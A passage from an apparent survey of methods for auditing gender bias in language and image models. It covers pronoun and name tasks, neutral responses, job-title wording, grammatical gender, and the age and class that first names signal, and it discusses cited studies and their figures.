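Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a comparable effect in an earlier generation of commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro). They combined 45 jobs with 20 sentences such as "The cashier received compliments for [her/his] friendly demeanor". In three tasks, the models had to fill in a blanked-out pronoun, supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, or say which of two finished sentences was more likely. The prompts required a gendered pronoun, so "they" was not an option. In a fourth task, the models listed ten possible first names for a person in the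 job.

For each task, Döll and colleagues fitted a line relating the female share of a model's answers about a job to women's share of that job's US workforce. For a job in which half the workers are women, the fitted lines predict that GPT-4o will use female pronouns 38% of the time when it fills in the blank and 40% when it continues the sentence, but 85% when it chooses between finished sentences. The other three models also leaned male in the first two tasks and female in the third. An auditor could report a bias in either direction by choosing the answer format.

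The lists of names were closer to an even gender split than the pronouns were. For a job with 5% women, the female share of GPT-4o's answers was 21% when it listed names and 6% when it continued sentences. For a job with 95% women, the shares were 53% and 74%.

The more balanced results for names don't mean that names reveal less bias than pronouns, because a model writing ten names at once can balance men against women within the list, which is impossible with a single pronoun. Döll and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the difference, and the list they print for a cashier alternates between women's and men's names throughout (Emily, John, Sarah, Michael and so on). They also set the temperature almost to zero, so even a slight preference for "he" in a sentence produces "he" nearly every time.

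The scoring also pushed the results toward gender balance. Döll and colleagues classed a name as unisex if less than 95% of its bearers in the United States had the same gender, and counted each unisex name as half male and half female. For designers, 66% of GPT-4o's names were unisex, so the female share for that job had to fall between 33% and 67%, whatever the remaining names were.

### What neutral responses do to a skew

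Researchers can split neutral answers evenly or discard them. The choice can determine the result when neutral answers are common, as they were in *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a study of animal stories from six models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model continued a prompt in which an animal says, "I must go to the river", followed by "Upon arriving". The researchers varied the animal (seven kinds), the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the randomness of the output, and obtained 23,800 stories of up to three sentences.

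They used software to sort the stories by the pronouns for the animal. The pronouns were masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. The remaining 57.2% counted as neutral, either because the model wrote "it" or because it only repeated a phrase such as "the bear". In a hand-checked sample, a fifth of the stories the software had labeled feminine were not, so the true feminine share may be lower.

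For comparison, Finkley and colleagues used a survey from *Bears Will Be Boys*, a data-journalism project that Walsh led for The Pudding. About 1,300 people continued nearly the same line, after a cover story that hid that the survey was about gender. They made 39.9% of the animals masculine and 13.4% feminine.

The final column below gives feminine stories as a share of all stories that assigned a gender:

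| | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine among gendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| All models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
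| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

People and models made almost the same share of animals masculine overall, but when they assigned a gender, people chose feminine 25% of the time and models 5%. Reporting only the masculine share would have hidden this difference.

That near match is partly a coincidence, however, because the survey asked only about the river. When the destination was the river, 31.6% of the models' stories were masculine, well below the human figure, and 8% of their gendered stories were feminine. The models' skew (masculine minus feminine share) looks about the same as the survey respondents' if neutral stories stay in the denominator (0.29 for the models and 0.27 for people), but much larger if they are excluded (0.84 and 0.50).

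The larger figures describe only the stories that assigned a gender. Using them to predict what a model would do if it had to choose every time assumes that the neutral stories would split in the same proportions as the gendered ones, which the data don't guarantee. GPT-4o made 2.8% of its animals feminine and left 57% neutral, so if it had to assign a gender in every story, the feminine share could be anything from 2.8% to almost 60%.

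Finkley and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on neutrality can worsen gender bias by nearly erasing female characters while male ones remain. The river stories fit this description, since the models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine animals than people did and about four-fifths fewer feminine ones. The differences between models fit it less well. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, yet it had by far the highest feminine share among its gendered stories, close to that of the survey respondents. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral and had feminine shares of about 3%. Six models are too few to settle the matter, and Mistral was very neutral and wrote almost no female characters. But the table gives no general reason to think a model would write more female animals if it were less neutral.

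The stories also don't show why the models avoid gender. In a statement from the University of Washington (2026), Walsh hypothesized that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and noted that researchers can only probe most of these systems from the outside. OLMo 3 is an exception, because researchers could compare its training stages to see when the neutral pronouns appear.

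The survey is a limited baseline. Its participants were readers of one outlet, more of them women than men, and their neutral answers differed from the models'. About 3% of people used "they" for the animal, whereas the models used "they" for a single animal in only two of the 23,800 stories. Counting "they", "it" and "the bear" together hides this difference, which would matter more in stories about people, where "they" can describe a nonbinary person and "it" would usually be an insult.

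All the stories also came from one sentence frame. "Upon arriving," calls for a subject, so the model has to choose between "he", "it" and "the bear" almost at once, and a three-sentence story may not need to mention the animal again. Finkley and colleagues judged that the destination had no major effect, but changing "river" to "store" raised the masculine share from 31.6% to 45.8%, mostly by reducing the share of neutral stories. The feminine share stayed below 3% for all four destinations, so the scarcity of female animals is the more robust finding, although it has not been tested with a different opening line.

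### Why stories about jobs lean the other way

Stories about people at work show the opposite pattern. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. All ten models underrepresented men relative to the American labor force. Yet when occupations were ranked by their share of female characters, each model's ranking matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched the actual workforce.

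Both studies tested GPT-4o. Its animals were masculine 14 times as often as feminine, but in its stories about jobs, the male share was on average 19 percentage points below men's actual share of those jobs. OLMo 3 shows a similar contrast. Its animals were mostly neutral and otherwise mostly masculine, but when Gadhia and colleagues asked it for stories about workers, it wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would predict in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

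The obvious difference is that one task is about animals and the other about people. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have trained their models to avoid well-known gender stereotypes, such as those about doctors and nurses, but not stereotypes about animals. Chen and colleagues suspect that such training explains the surplus of women. As evidence, they note that GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text.

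The tasks also differ in whether they asked for a name, which affects the count of neutral responses. Chen and colleagues asked for "the full name of the main character" and inferred gender from it. Their prompt left very little room for a neutral response, and they discarded the few names that their software rated as almost perfectly balanced. Finkley and colleagues didn't ask for a name, and more than half of their stories were neutral. If a request for a name turned most of GPT-4o's neutral animals into female ones, the two results would be compatible. The request might also favor women directly, if the names a model most readily generates for a protagonist are women's.

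Reading gender from names does help when a story is in the first person and contains no "he" or "she" for the main character. Gadhia and colleagues found this in 15.9% of their stories about workers whose gender the prompt had stated. Counting only pronouns would have classified those workers as neutral, so the researchers used a classifier that also considers names and titles.

Stories about jobs don't always produce a large surplus of women, either. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of only about 2% between men and women across 25 occupations, with slightly more women. In the condition meant to reduce bias, Claude's stories featured exactly 12 women and 12 men for 21 of the 25 jobs. If an independent coin toss decided the gender in each story, a job would have an exact tie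 only about 16% of the time. Something in the procedure must have balanced the stories against one another, much as a model can balance a list of ten names.

An auditor could find out which difference matters by running the missing combinations on the same models: animal stories that require a full name, and job stories that open with "Upon arriving" and don't ask for one. If the named animals turned out mostly female, the request for a name would explain much of the contrast. If they stayed mostly male, the cause would have to be how the models treat animals and people, or another difference between the tasks, such as length. The job stories averaged almost 1,400 words, which gives a model many more chances to use a pronoun than a three-sentence animal story does.

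## Job titles, relative clauses and the noun “person”

Most of the probes described so far name a job by its title. An auditor who suspects that the word "doctor" itself suggests a man can describe the work instead, as in "a person who treats patients". This replaces the title with a general noun and a relative clause (a clause that describes a noun). Keeping the title and adding a relative clause, as in "a doctor who treats children", instead gives the model new information, so a change in the answer may be justified.

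### Minimal pairs for one job

Linguists separate such effects with minimal pairs, which are phrases that differ in as little as possible. Each of these could begin a sentence that continues "said that":

| Pair | What changes |
|---|---|
| the doctor / the person who is a doctor | Adds "person" and a relative clause, keeps the title |
| the person who is a doctor / the person who treats patients | Replaces the title with a description |
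| the person who treats patients / the person treating patients | Removes the relative clause, keeps the description |
| the person who treats patients / the individual who treats patients | Changes the noun |
| the person / the person who treats patients | Adds the work |
| the doctor / the doctor who treats children | Adds a fact about the doctor |

Replacing "the doctor" with "the person who treats patients" combines the changes in the top two rows. Suppose the skew is 0.40 for "the doctor", 0.35 for "the person who is a doctor" and 0.10 for "the person who treats patients". The new construction lowers the skew by 0.05, and removing the job title lowers it by another 0.25. An auditor who tests only the first and last phrases sees a fall of 0.30 and can't tell how much each change contributed.

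Replacing a job title with a description also usually changes the meaning. Nurses treat patients too, so the lower skew might come from a mixture of doctors and nurses rather than from weaker assumptions about doctors. A longer description would narrow the meaning, but it would also add verbs, and changing the verb alone shifted GPT-2's pronouns.

### Titles and descriptions in image generators

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) compares job titles with descriptions of the same jobs in prompts for text-to-image models. Its benchmark, MAGBIG, covers 150 occupations in nine languages. A direct prompt asks for a photo of the face of "an insurance agent", and the matching indirect prompt asks for "a person who sells insurance as a profession". The benchmark also has prompts with adjectives ("an ambitious person") and,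 for five languages, feminine job titles. Native speakers checked the machine translations and corrected about 10% of them. Five models each generated 100 images per prompt for 3,630 prompts, more than 1.8 million images in all.

The English template for MAGBIG's indirect prompts always contains a relative clause. The published examples in the other eight languages do too, although Chinese, Japanese and Korean put the clause before the noun. The indirect prompts therefore change the job title, the noun and the construction together. MAGBIG has no prompts like "a person who is an insurance agent", which would separate these changes.

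Software classified each face as male or female, and Friedrich and colleagues measured how far each prompt was from an even split:

*score = average over prompts of | female share − 0.5 |*

A model that always draws equal numbers of men and women scores 0, and one that draws a single gender for each job scores 0.5. On average, indirect prompts scored substantially lower than direct ones but still far above the level expected by chance. That level was itself set high, because Friedrich and colleagues simulated it with a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the 0.05 for the share of heads in 100 coin tosses. The improvement was greatest in French and in a model called AltDiffusion. For the two models with published significance tests, direct and indirect prompts differed significantly in 11 of 14 comparisons. The exceptions were Chinese in AltDiffusion, and English and Spanish in MultiFusion.

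Indirect wording reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Feminine titles produced almost only women, even for jobs such as firefighter, so the models could draw women in these jobs but often didn't when the prompt left gender open.

The descriptions also made the images less reliable. The next table gives the median number of attempts each model needed to produce 100 images with a recognizable face:

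| Model | Job title | Description |
|---|---|---|
| MultiFusion | 109 | 122 |
| AltDiffusion | 108 | 114 |
| Lumina | 100 | 105 |
| MuLan | 105 | 118 |
| CogView | 100 | 106 |

The increase was between 5% and 12%. The images also matched the job title slightly less well, according to a model that scores how closely a picture fits a text. Friedrich and colleagues found that descriptions tended to produce people working against a detailed background, whereas titles produced close portraits. Descriptions would therefore be worse for making portraits but might be better for illustrating a job.

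The loss of accuracy also complicates the bias result, because a model that doesn't understand a prompt can look fair. When Friedrich and colleagues used languages that a model had not learned, its bias scores fell almost to the level of chance, and its pictures had little to do with the job. Poorer understanding could also explain some of the improvement from indirect prompts. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the pictures from those prompts still matched the job titles much better than they matched a prompt for "a person" with no job.

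### Languages without a neutral title

In English, "doctor" leaves gender open. A German translator has to choose between the masculine *Doktor* and the feminine *Doktorin*. By convention, *Doktor* can also refer to someone whose gender is unknown, a usage known as the generic masculine. Arabic, French, Italian and Spanish have similar conventions. If an auditor translates "a photo of a doctor" into one of these languages using the masculine noun, a picture of a man is hard to interpret. The model may associate doctors with men, or it may be responding to the noun's gender.

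MAGBIG uses masculine titles in its direct prompts for these languages. Its indirect prompts avoid the titles, but the word for "person" also has a grammatical gender. It is feminine in German, French, Italian and Spanish (*eine Person*, *une personne*) and masculine in the Arabic prompts. In French, replacing the title with a description therefore also changes the main noun from masculine to feminine, which could be one reason the skew fell so much there. Grammatical gender can't explain all of the changes, because AltDiffusion's scores also changed significantly in English, Japanese and Korean, where nouns have no gender.

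Some German writers use a "gender star" to include everyone, as in *Jurist\*in* for a lawyer. The star gave slightly lower bias scores than either masculine titles or descriptions, but it tended to change men in the images to women, not the reverse. Friedrich and colleagues trace this to how the models split words. *Jurist\*in* becomes "Jurist", "\*" and "in", which is the feminine *Juristin* plus a star that the models seem to ignore. If so, the star worked as a weak feminine cue, which would lower the score for jobs the models draw as male and could raise it for jobs they draw as female.

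*Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of grammatical gender. The researchers chose 200 nouns from five languages whose grammatical gender conflicts with the gender stereotype, such as the feminine French *une sentinelle* ("guard") and the masculine German *der Wildfang* ("tomboy"). Three image models generated images of people from these nouns and from their English and Chinese translations. With masculine nouns, 73% of the images showed men, compared with 22% for the English translations. The difference was significant in all 15 combinations of language and model.

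Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect. They raised the share of women by only 3 percentage points over English, to 38%, and the results varied widely. In French, Flux drew women 53% of the time with feminine nouns and 15% with the English translations. In German, DALL-E 3 drew women less often with feminine nouns (25%) than in English (53%). Compared with Chinese, feminine nouns raised the share of women by 18 points. Saeed and colleagues suspect that developers have reduced bias more in English than in Chinese, but they acknowledge that they can't prove this with their data.

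The translations make it uncertain how much of this is due to grammar. An English "tomboy" is by definition a girl, so the English prompt contains a gender cue that the German noun may lack. The gendered prompts also mark gender on other words, as in the French *un seul* and *engagé* for masculine nouns and *une seule* and *engagée* for feminine ones. But translating the masculine nouns into Chinese, which has no grammatical gender, produced far fewer men than the originals did, so changes in meaning during translation are unlikely to account for most of the effect.

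None of the 200 nouns has a counterpart of the other gender, as *Doktor* has in *Doktorin*, so the experiment can't show how models interpret a generic masculine title. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) comes closer to that question with Dutch, where titles that were once masculine are increasingly used for everyone. The researchers trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books and gave it sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). They then tested whether the model's numerical representation of "plumber" in that sentence lay on the male or the female side of a boundary fitted to words like "man" and "woman".

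The generic titles usually fell on the male side, even when the subject of the sentence was a woman. The model might still call the plumber "she" later, since it may keep the plumber's gender in its representation of "she" and a male association in its representation of "plumber", and use either when it fills in a later pronoun. Even so, the result suggests that an auditor shouldn't assume a generic title is neutral for the model because dictionaries define it as neutral.

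Klein and colleagues note that some Dutch feminine job titles, such as *directrice* for a female director, can sound belittling, and that speakers in Flanders use feminine titles more readily than speakers in the Netherlands. If a model's answer changes when the prompt uses a feminine title, the change could therefore reflect status or region as well as gender.

### Adding a phrase to a job title

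An added phrase can move the skew even when the title stays. Two of the researchers who reworded the RoBERTa templates later compared four prompts for 62 jobs in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, generated 500 images for each job and prompt. These are the percentages of images that showed women, for five of the jobs in version 1.4:

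| Prompt | Doctor | Surgeon | Painter | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of the face of a … | 33.7 | 82.5 | 36.4 | 2.6 | 100 |
| A portrait photo of a … | 3.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 100 |
| A photo of a … smiling | 14.6 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 100 |
| A photo of a … at work | 57.6 | 82.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 100 |

Depending on the prompt, the share of women among the doctors the model drew ranged from almost zero to more than half. The share hardly changed for engineers and nurses. The word "portrait" gave the lowest share of women for about two-thirds of the jobs. The phrase "at work" had no consistent effect, raising the share among doctors and lowering it among painters.

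None of the four prompts contains a relative clause, but "at work" adds information much as "who is at work" would. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of "at work", because the prompt with that phrase also omits "the face of". Some prompts may also change which job the model draws. Seshadri and colleagues noticed that "president" in a prompt usually produced a head of state, whereas the captions in the training data also mentioned presidents of companies and associations. "Painter" could likewise mean an artist or a house painter.

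The wording also affected their main question, which was whether the model exaggerates the imbalance in its training images. They measured this in percentage points:

*amplification = | % women in generated images − 50 | − | % women in training images − 50 |*

Women made up 40.8% of the doctors in the training images, so amplification for doctors was 7.1 points with "the face of" and 37.0 with "a portrait photo". Average amplification across jobs and prompts was 12.57 points. This average fell to 4.35 when Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated images only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones, so a prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles the captions of men more than those of women.

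Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested the noun "person" in more recent image models in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations for five open models, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The activity prompts have the form "a person who is" doing something, so only the activity changes. The average share of women ranged from about 2% for football to 88% for baby care, so the content of a relative clause can greatly affect the gender of the people shown.

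Girrbach and colleagues also replaced "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". None of these caused a significant shift toward men or women. This is reassuring for auditors who have to pick a general noun, although shifts toward men for some activities could cancel shifts toward women for others. Their prompts for occupations say "a person working as". The study doesn't compare these with "a person who works as", so it doesn't test the effect of a relative clause.

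### “Person” in text

An older result on translation seems to contradict this, because a word for a person made the output more masculine. Turkish uses the same pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", so a system translating into English has to choose. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (Ciora, Iren and Alikhani, 2021) put 97 adjectives into two Turkish sentences and ran them through four commercial translators. One sentence means "he or she is [adjective]", and the other adds *birisi*, "someone". Adding *birisi* changed 74.07% of the feminine translations to masculine.

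That percentage covers very few sentences. Only 6.74% of the pronouns were feminine to begin with, and 74.07% equals 20 out of 27. About ten of the masculine translations (2.76%) became feminine, which left about 17 feminine translations out of 388, down from about 27. Most of the original feminine translations must have come from SYSTRAN, which used "she" for 24.5% of the adjectives, compared with 2% or 3% for the other systems.

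A second experiment in the same study shows why changes in both directions matter. Ciora and colleagues added adjectives to sentences about 1,617 jobs. Adding "good" turned 15% of the feminine translations masculine and 0.4% of the masculine ones feminine. Because masculine translations were so much more common, each rate corresponds to about 25 sentences, and the overall gender balance hardly changed. Adding "bad" did shift the balance, turning about 58 sentences masculine and only about three feminine. One system translated a Turkish sentence about an intensive care nurse with "she", but switched to "he" when the nurse was "very bad".

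The added Turkish word is a pronoun, and the sentence has no relative clause. "Someone who is" appears only in Ciora and colleagues' English gloss. Their result concerns the effect of mentioning a person, and it comes from translation systems as they were in April 2021.

In older language models, the noun "person" also affected the tone of the output. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021) had eight versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo continue phrases such as "An autistic Muslim man", and scored the results from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average was 0.32 for "person", 0.31 for "transgender person", 0.26 for "woman" and 0.22 for "man". The two phrases containing "person" scored highest, so the score for "transgender person" may reflect the noun more than the gender label. Testing phrases such as "transgender woman" would help separate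 the two effects. The ranking also depended on how the prompt began. In the smallest GPT-2 model, "man" scored lowest of the four, but highest when the prompt began with "Once upon a time".

Magee and colleagues also compared identity-first wording, which puts the disability before the noun ("a disabled person"), with person-first wording, which puts it after ("a person with a disability"). The person-first version consistently scored higher in the smallest GPT-2 model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test provides little evidence about how relative clauses affect gender skew, because "with a disability" is not a relative clause and the test measured tone.

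None of these experiments, including the recent ones on image models, changes a relative clause while keeping the noun and the described work the same. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) presents HolisticBias, a dataset of about 460,000 sentences that combines nearly 600 descriptors with 26 templates and a list of nouns that includes "woman", "man" and "person". Some templates contain a relative clause, such as "What do you think about [people] who are [descriptor]?", but the dataset doesn't isolate the clause's effect because a descriptor's position usually depends on the descriptor itself. "Left-handed" goes before the noun and "with asthma" after it, so comparing the two positions would also compare different groups of people.

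A few descriptors appear in both positions, including "hard-of-hearing" before the noun and "who is hard of hearing" after it. These pairs would allow a fairly clean test of the relative clause's effect, and combining them with "woman" and "man" would show whether the clause changes a gap in how models treat women and men. Smith and colleagues instead used the dataset to compare how models respond to different descriptors. In two of their published examples, a chatbot told both "a woman who is hard of hearing" and "an autistic dad" that it was sorry to hear that.

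## First names and pronouns as signals of gender

To measure a treatment gap, most auditors signal gender with first names, which look natural at the top of a résumé or e-mail. Others use pronouns, explicit labels or chat histories that suggest the user's gender. First names convey much more than gender, and pronouns also convey some extra information.

### What else a first name conveys

Names go in and out of fashion, so they suggest when a person was born. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, showed 830 people up to ten names each from a list of 228 American first names, and asked how old an average person with each name would be. The average guesses ranged from 16 for Cayden to 67 for Deloris. Older-sounding names were also much more likely to sound white than Black. No name on the list sounded both old and Black, even though Johfre included 21 names that were distinctive of Black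 men in the early twentieth century.

The gender a name signals can depend on the country. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out that Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, and that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Using data from five surveys in the United States, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) found that racially distinctive names also signal social class (*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*). *Beware of names* (2026), a survey of 900 people in Italy, Germany and the United States, found that names often signal several attributes at once.

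How a language model handles a name depends partly on how common the name is in its training text. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers found this effect, as well as effects from the number of tokens the model splits the name into and from famous people who share it. If the women's names in an audit are rarer than the men's, a model may handle them differently for that reason alone.

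Using only common names reduces this problem and still covers most people, but it leaves out most of the names that a model will encounter. Gautam and colleagues cite a century of Israeli population records in which names that occurred more than 100 times belonged to 91% of people but made up under 3% of distinct names.

### How an age effect can pass for a gender effect

A comparison of male and female first names can easily become a comparison of ages too, as American birth records show. The Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1950s* counts 329,933 boys named Gary and 341,348 girls named Debra, but Emily and Joshua are not among that decade's 200 most popular names. In the agency's *Top names of the 1990s*, Emily ranks third for girls, with 237,262, and Joshua ranks fourth for boys, with 329,192. Debra has been outside the thousand most popular names since 1998, according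 to NBC San Diego. A typical Gary or Debra is now about 70, while a typical Emily or Joshua is about 30.

Suppose a model ignores gender when it suggests a salary, but suggests $5,000 more for people whose names sound older:

| | Man | Woman | Woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 1950s name | Gary: $95,000 | Debra: $95,000 | $0 |
| Typical 1990s name | Joshua: $90,000 | Emily: $90,000 | $0 |

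An auditor who compares Emily with Gary will find that the model offers women $5,000 less, while one who compares Debra with Joshua will find that it offers women $5,000 more. Both would be measuring the same age effect. Checking the names' popularity and gender would not reveal the problem, because all four are common and clearly gendered. Gary and Joshua have almost the same number of bearers in their respective decades.

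The measured gap is a sum of two effects:

*measured gap = gender effect + effect of the age difference between the names*

If the model also suggested $2,000 less for women, the first auditor would report a gap of −$7,000 and the second a gap of +$3,000. Averaging the two gives −$2,000, the true gender effect, because the opposite age effects cancel. This works only if age has the same effect for both genders. If the model penalised age in women but not in men, the auditor would need to compare Debra with Gary and Emily with Joshua and report both results. Adding more names doesn't help if the women's names are still younger on average than the men's.

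Birth records are only a rough guide to how old a name sounds. Johfre found that people's guesses at the average age of those with a given name were often inaccurate, especially for names that have been popular for a long time. For example, people guessed that those named Anna, Catherine, Charlie or Carrie were younger than they are. The age that matters in an audit of a language model is the one the model infers, which may differ from both the records and people's guesses.

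Part of the difference in callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment could also reflect age. They chose names that were distinctive of Black or white babies born in Massachusetts from 1974 to 1979, but Johfre's participants judged people with the Black-sounding names to be significantly younger than people with the white-sounding ones. Names are more likely to have this effect in a prompt that contains little else than in a résumé with dates from which the reader can work out the applicant's age.

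### Name choice in studies of people

Researchers who use names to signal race have examined this problem more closely than those who use them to signal gender. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 audits that had sent messages to employers, landlords and others under racially distinctive names. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceive those names, and more than a third had reused an existing list, usually Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

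Gaddis then asked 7,881 people which race or ethnicity they associated with each of several names from a list of 200. DaQuan and Jabari show why birth records were not enough. In New York State, about 92% of the children with each name had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris' mothers. Participants identified 91.8% of the Black names as Black when the mothers were in the least educated quarter, but only 59.5% when they were in the most educated quarter. The rate also varied with the surname, from 82.5% with a typically Black surname to 75.0% with no surname and 66.5% with a typically white one.

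Participants also identified Black women's names as Black slightly less often than Black men's (71.9% versus 77.3%). This could distort an audit that compares the genders. Suppose that employers' callback rate is 4 percentage points lower for applicants they take to be Black, regardless of gender. The average penalty would be 3.1 points for the Black men's names and 2.9 for the women's, a negligible difference. The difference could be much larger for individual names, though. More than 95% of participants identified DaShawn as Black when the surname matched, but fewer than 65% identified Bria. In an audit using those two names, the woman's callback rate would be more than a percentage point higher, even though gender had no effect.

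Gaddis's survey measured perceptions, so it can't show by itself that different names would have changed an audit's result. Gaddis does point to three audits from around the same time that compared job applicants with degrees from for-profit and non-profit colleges but differed in their findings on racial discrimination. The one that found no discrimination used generic or white-sounding first names with Black surnames. The audits differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the names affected the results.

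Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found that the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. They then repeated an earlier experiment by Christopher DeSante, using other names, to show that the choice of names matters. In a gender audit, two women's names can differ in perceived traits that affect the decision, so the result for one pair of names is weak evidence about women and men in general.

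### Objections to reading gender off names

Gautam and colleagues go further and question whether researchers should link names to gender or race at all. They object, among other things, that researchers can't know how accurate such links are without asking the people concerned. They cite a survey of nearly 20,000 authors of academic articles in which software that guesses gender or race from names was wrong in 4.6% to 86% of cases, depending on the tool, and in up to 100% of cases for some groups. Those rates came mostly from authors in the United States, so they would not apply to users in India, for example.

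Names can also be ambiguous. If a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60% female and a researcher counts everyone called Miaoran as a woman, the researcher will misclassify every man with that name. Excluding ambiguous names would remove many Chinese people from the data, because many Chinese names lose their association with gender when written in Roman letters.

Software that assigns a gender to every name raises ethical objections. It often misgenders transgender people, and it nearly always misgenders non-binary people because it has no category for them. According to research that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who changed their names chose a gender-neutral one.

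These objections apply most strongly to studies that classify real people. An audit with invented applicants misgenders nobody and relies only on the gender a reader infers from the name. Gautam and colleagues accept that some names may be a more valid measure of perceived gender than of gender identity. Their point about exclusion still applies, because an audit that uses only strongly gendered names doesn't show how a model treats someone called Alex or Miaoran. Its findings about "women" cover only people with recognisably female names, usually American ones.

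### How models represent the gender of a first name

An and colleagues tested what gender four small open models infer from 470 American first names, ranging from strongly male to strongly female. They asked each model, "Is [name] male or female?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The probability of "female" correlated with the share of people with that name who are female in birth data, at 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Mistral 7B. The question didn't offer "unknown" as an answer, so these figures show how well a forced answer follows the birth data, not how often the models would infer a gender when not asked.

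They also looked at how the models represent each name internally, as a long list of numbers called an embedding. An and colleagues took nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and found the direction in which the embeddings within each pair differed most. They then measured how far each name lay along that direction:

*gender score = (embedding of the name) · (gender direction)*

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A higher score means the name is closer to the female end. These scores also correlated with the birth data, but more weakly (0.65 in Llama and 0.40 in Mistral).

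A name's gender score depended on the person's job. Describing someone as a nurse raised both the score and the probability of "female", while stereotypically male jobs lowered them. The shift was greatest for gender-ambiguous names such as Jody. Strongly male and female names mostly kept their gender in three of the four models, but not in OLMo.

A gender-neutral name can be an unreliable baseline for an audit because the model may infer gender from the occupation. It may associate "Jody" with a woman on a nurse's résumé and with a man on a surgeon's. The measured difference between "Jody" and "Emily" would then be small for nurses and larger for surgeons, even if the model treated gender identically in both jobs.

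To test whether names affect a decision, An and colleagues also put each of the 470 names into the same biographies, with pronouns removed, and asked the models for the person's occupation. Llama recognised dietitians more often when a larger share of people with the name were women (a correlation of 0.68 between that share and its success rate) and pastors more often when a smaller share were (−0.55). These correlations measure how consistently the success rate changed with the share of women, so they can be high even when the rate hardly changes.

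In one example, Llama described the writer of a book of Christian devotions as a pastor when the writer was named Luis, Logan or Jerre, but as a journalist when the name was Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete. Khadijah is a traditional Muslim name, so religion could explain that answer as easily as gender, but it doesn't explain the answers for Alejandra and Margarete.

The internal scores only partly predicted the decisions. In Llama, for example, they did not reflect the bias for nurses and journalists, and they indicated a bias for physicians and accountants that was absent from the model's answers.

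### Knowing what a name suggests and acting on it

A model can associate a name with age or class without that association affecting its decisions. Abdullah X tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026), using surnames from Chile, where some surnames are closely linked to elite neighbourhoods. The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, because elite surnames are also unusual and a model might react to their rarity rather than to their status.

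Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points among universities or schools of different status according to where a person with each surname had probably studied. Seven gave high-status institutions significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, the one model for which it was not significant, to 62 for Gemini. All eight also gave these institutions more points for elite surnames than for rare ones, so rarity alone does not explain the results.

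The same models then scored applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Changing a common surname to an elite one made almost no difference to the scores. For five models, including Gemini, Abdullah X could conclude that any effect was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, a limit set in advance. The other three results were less precise or close to the limit. The strength of a model's association did not reliably predict the effect on its decisions, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

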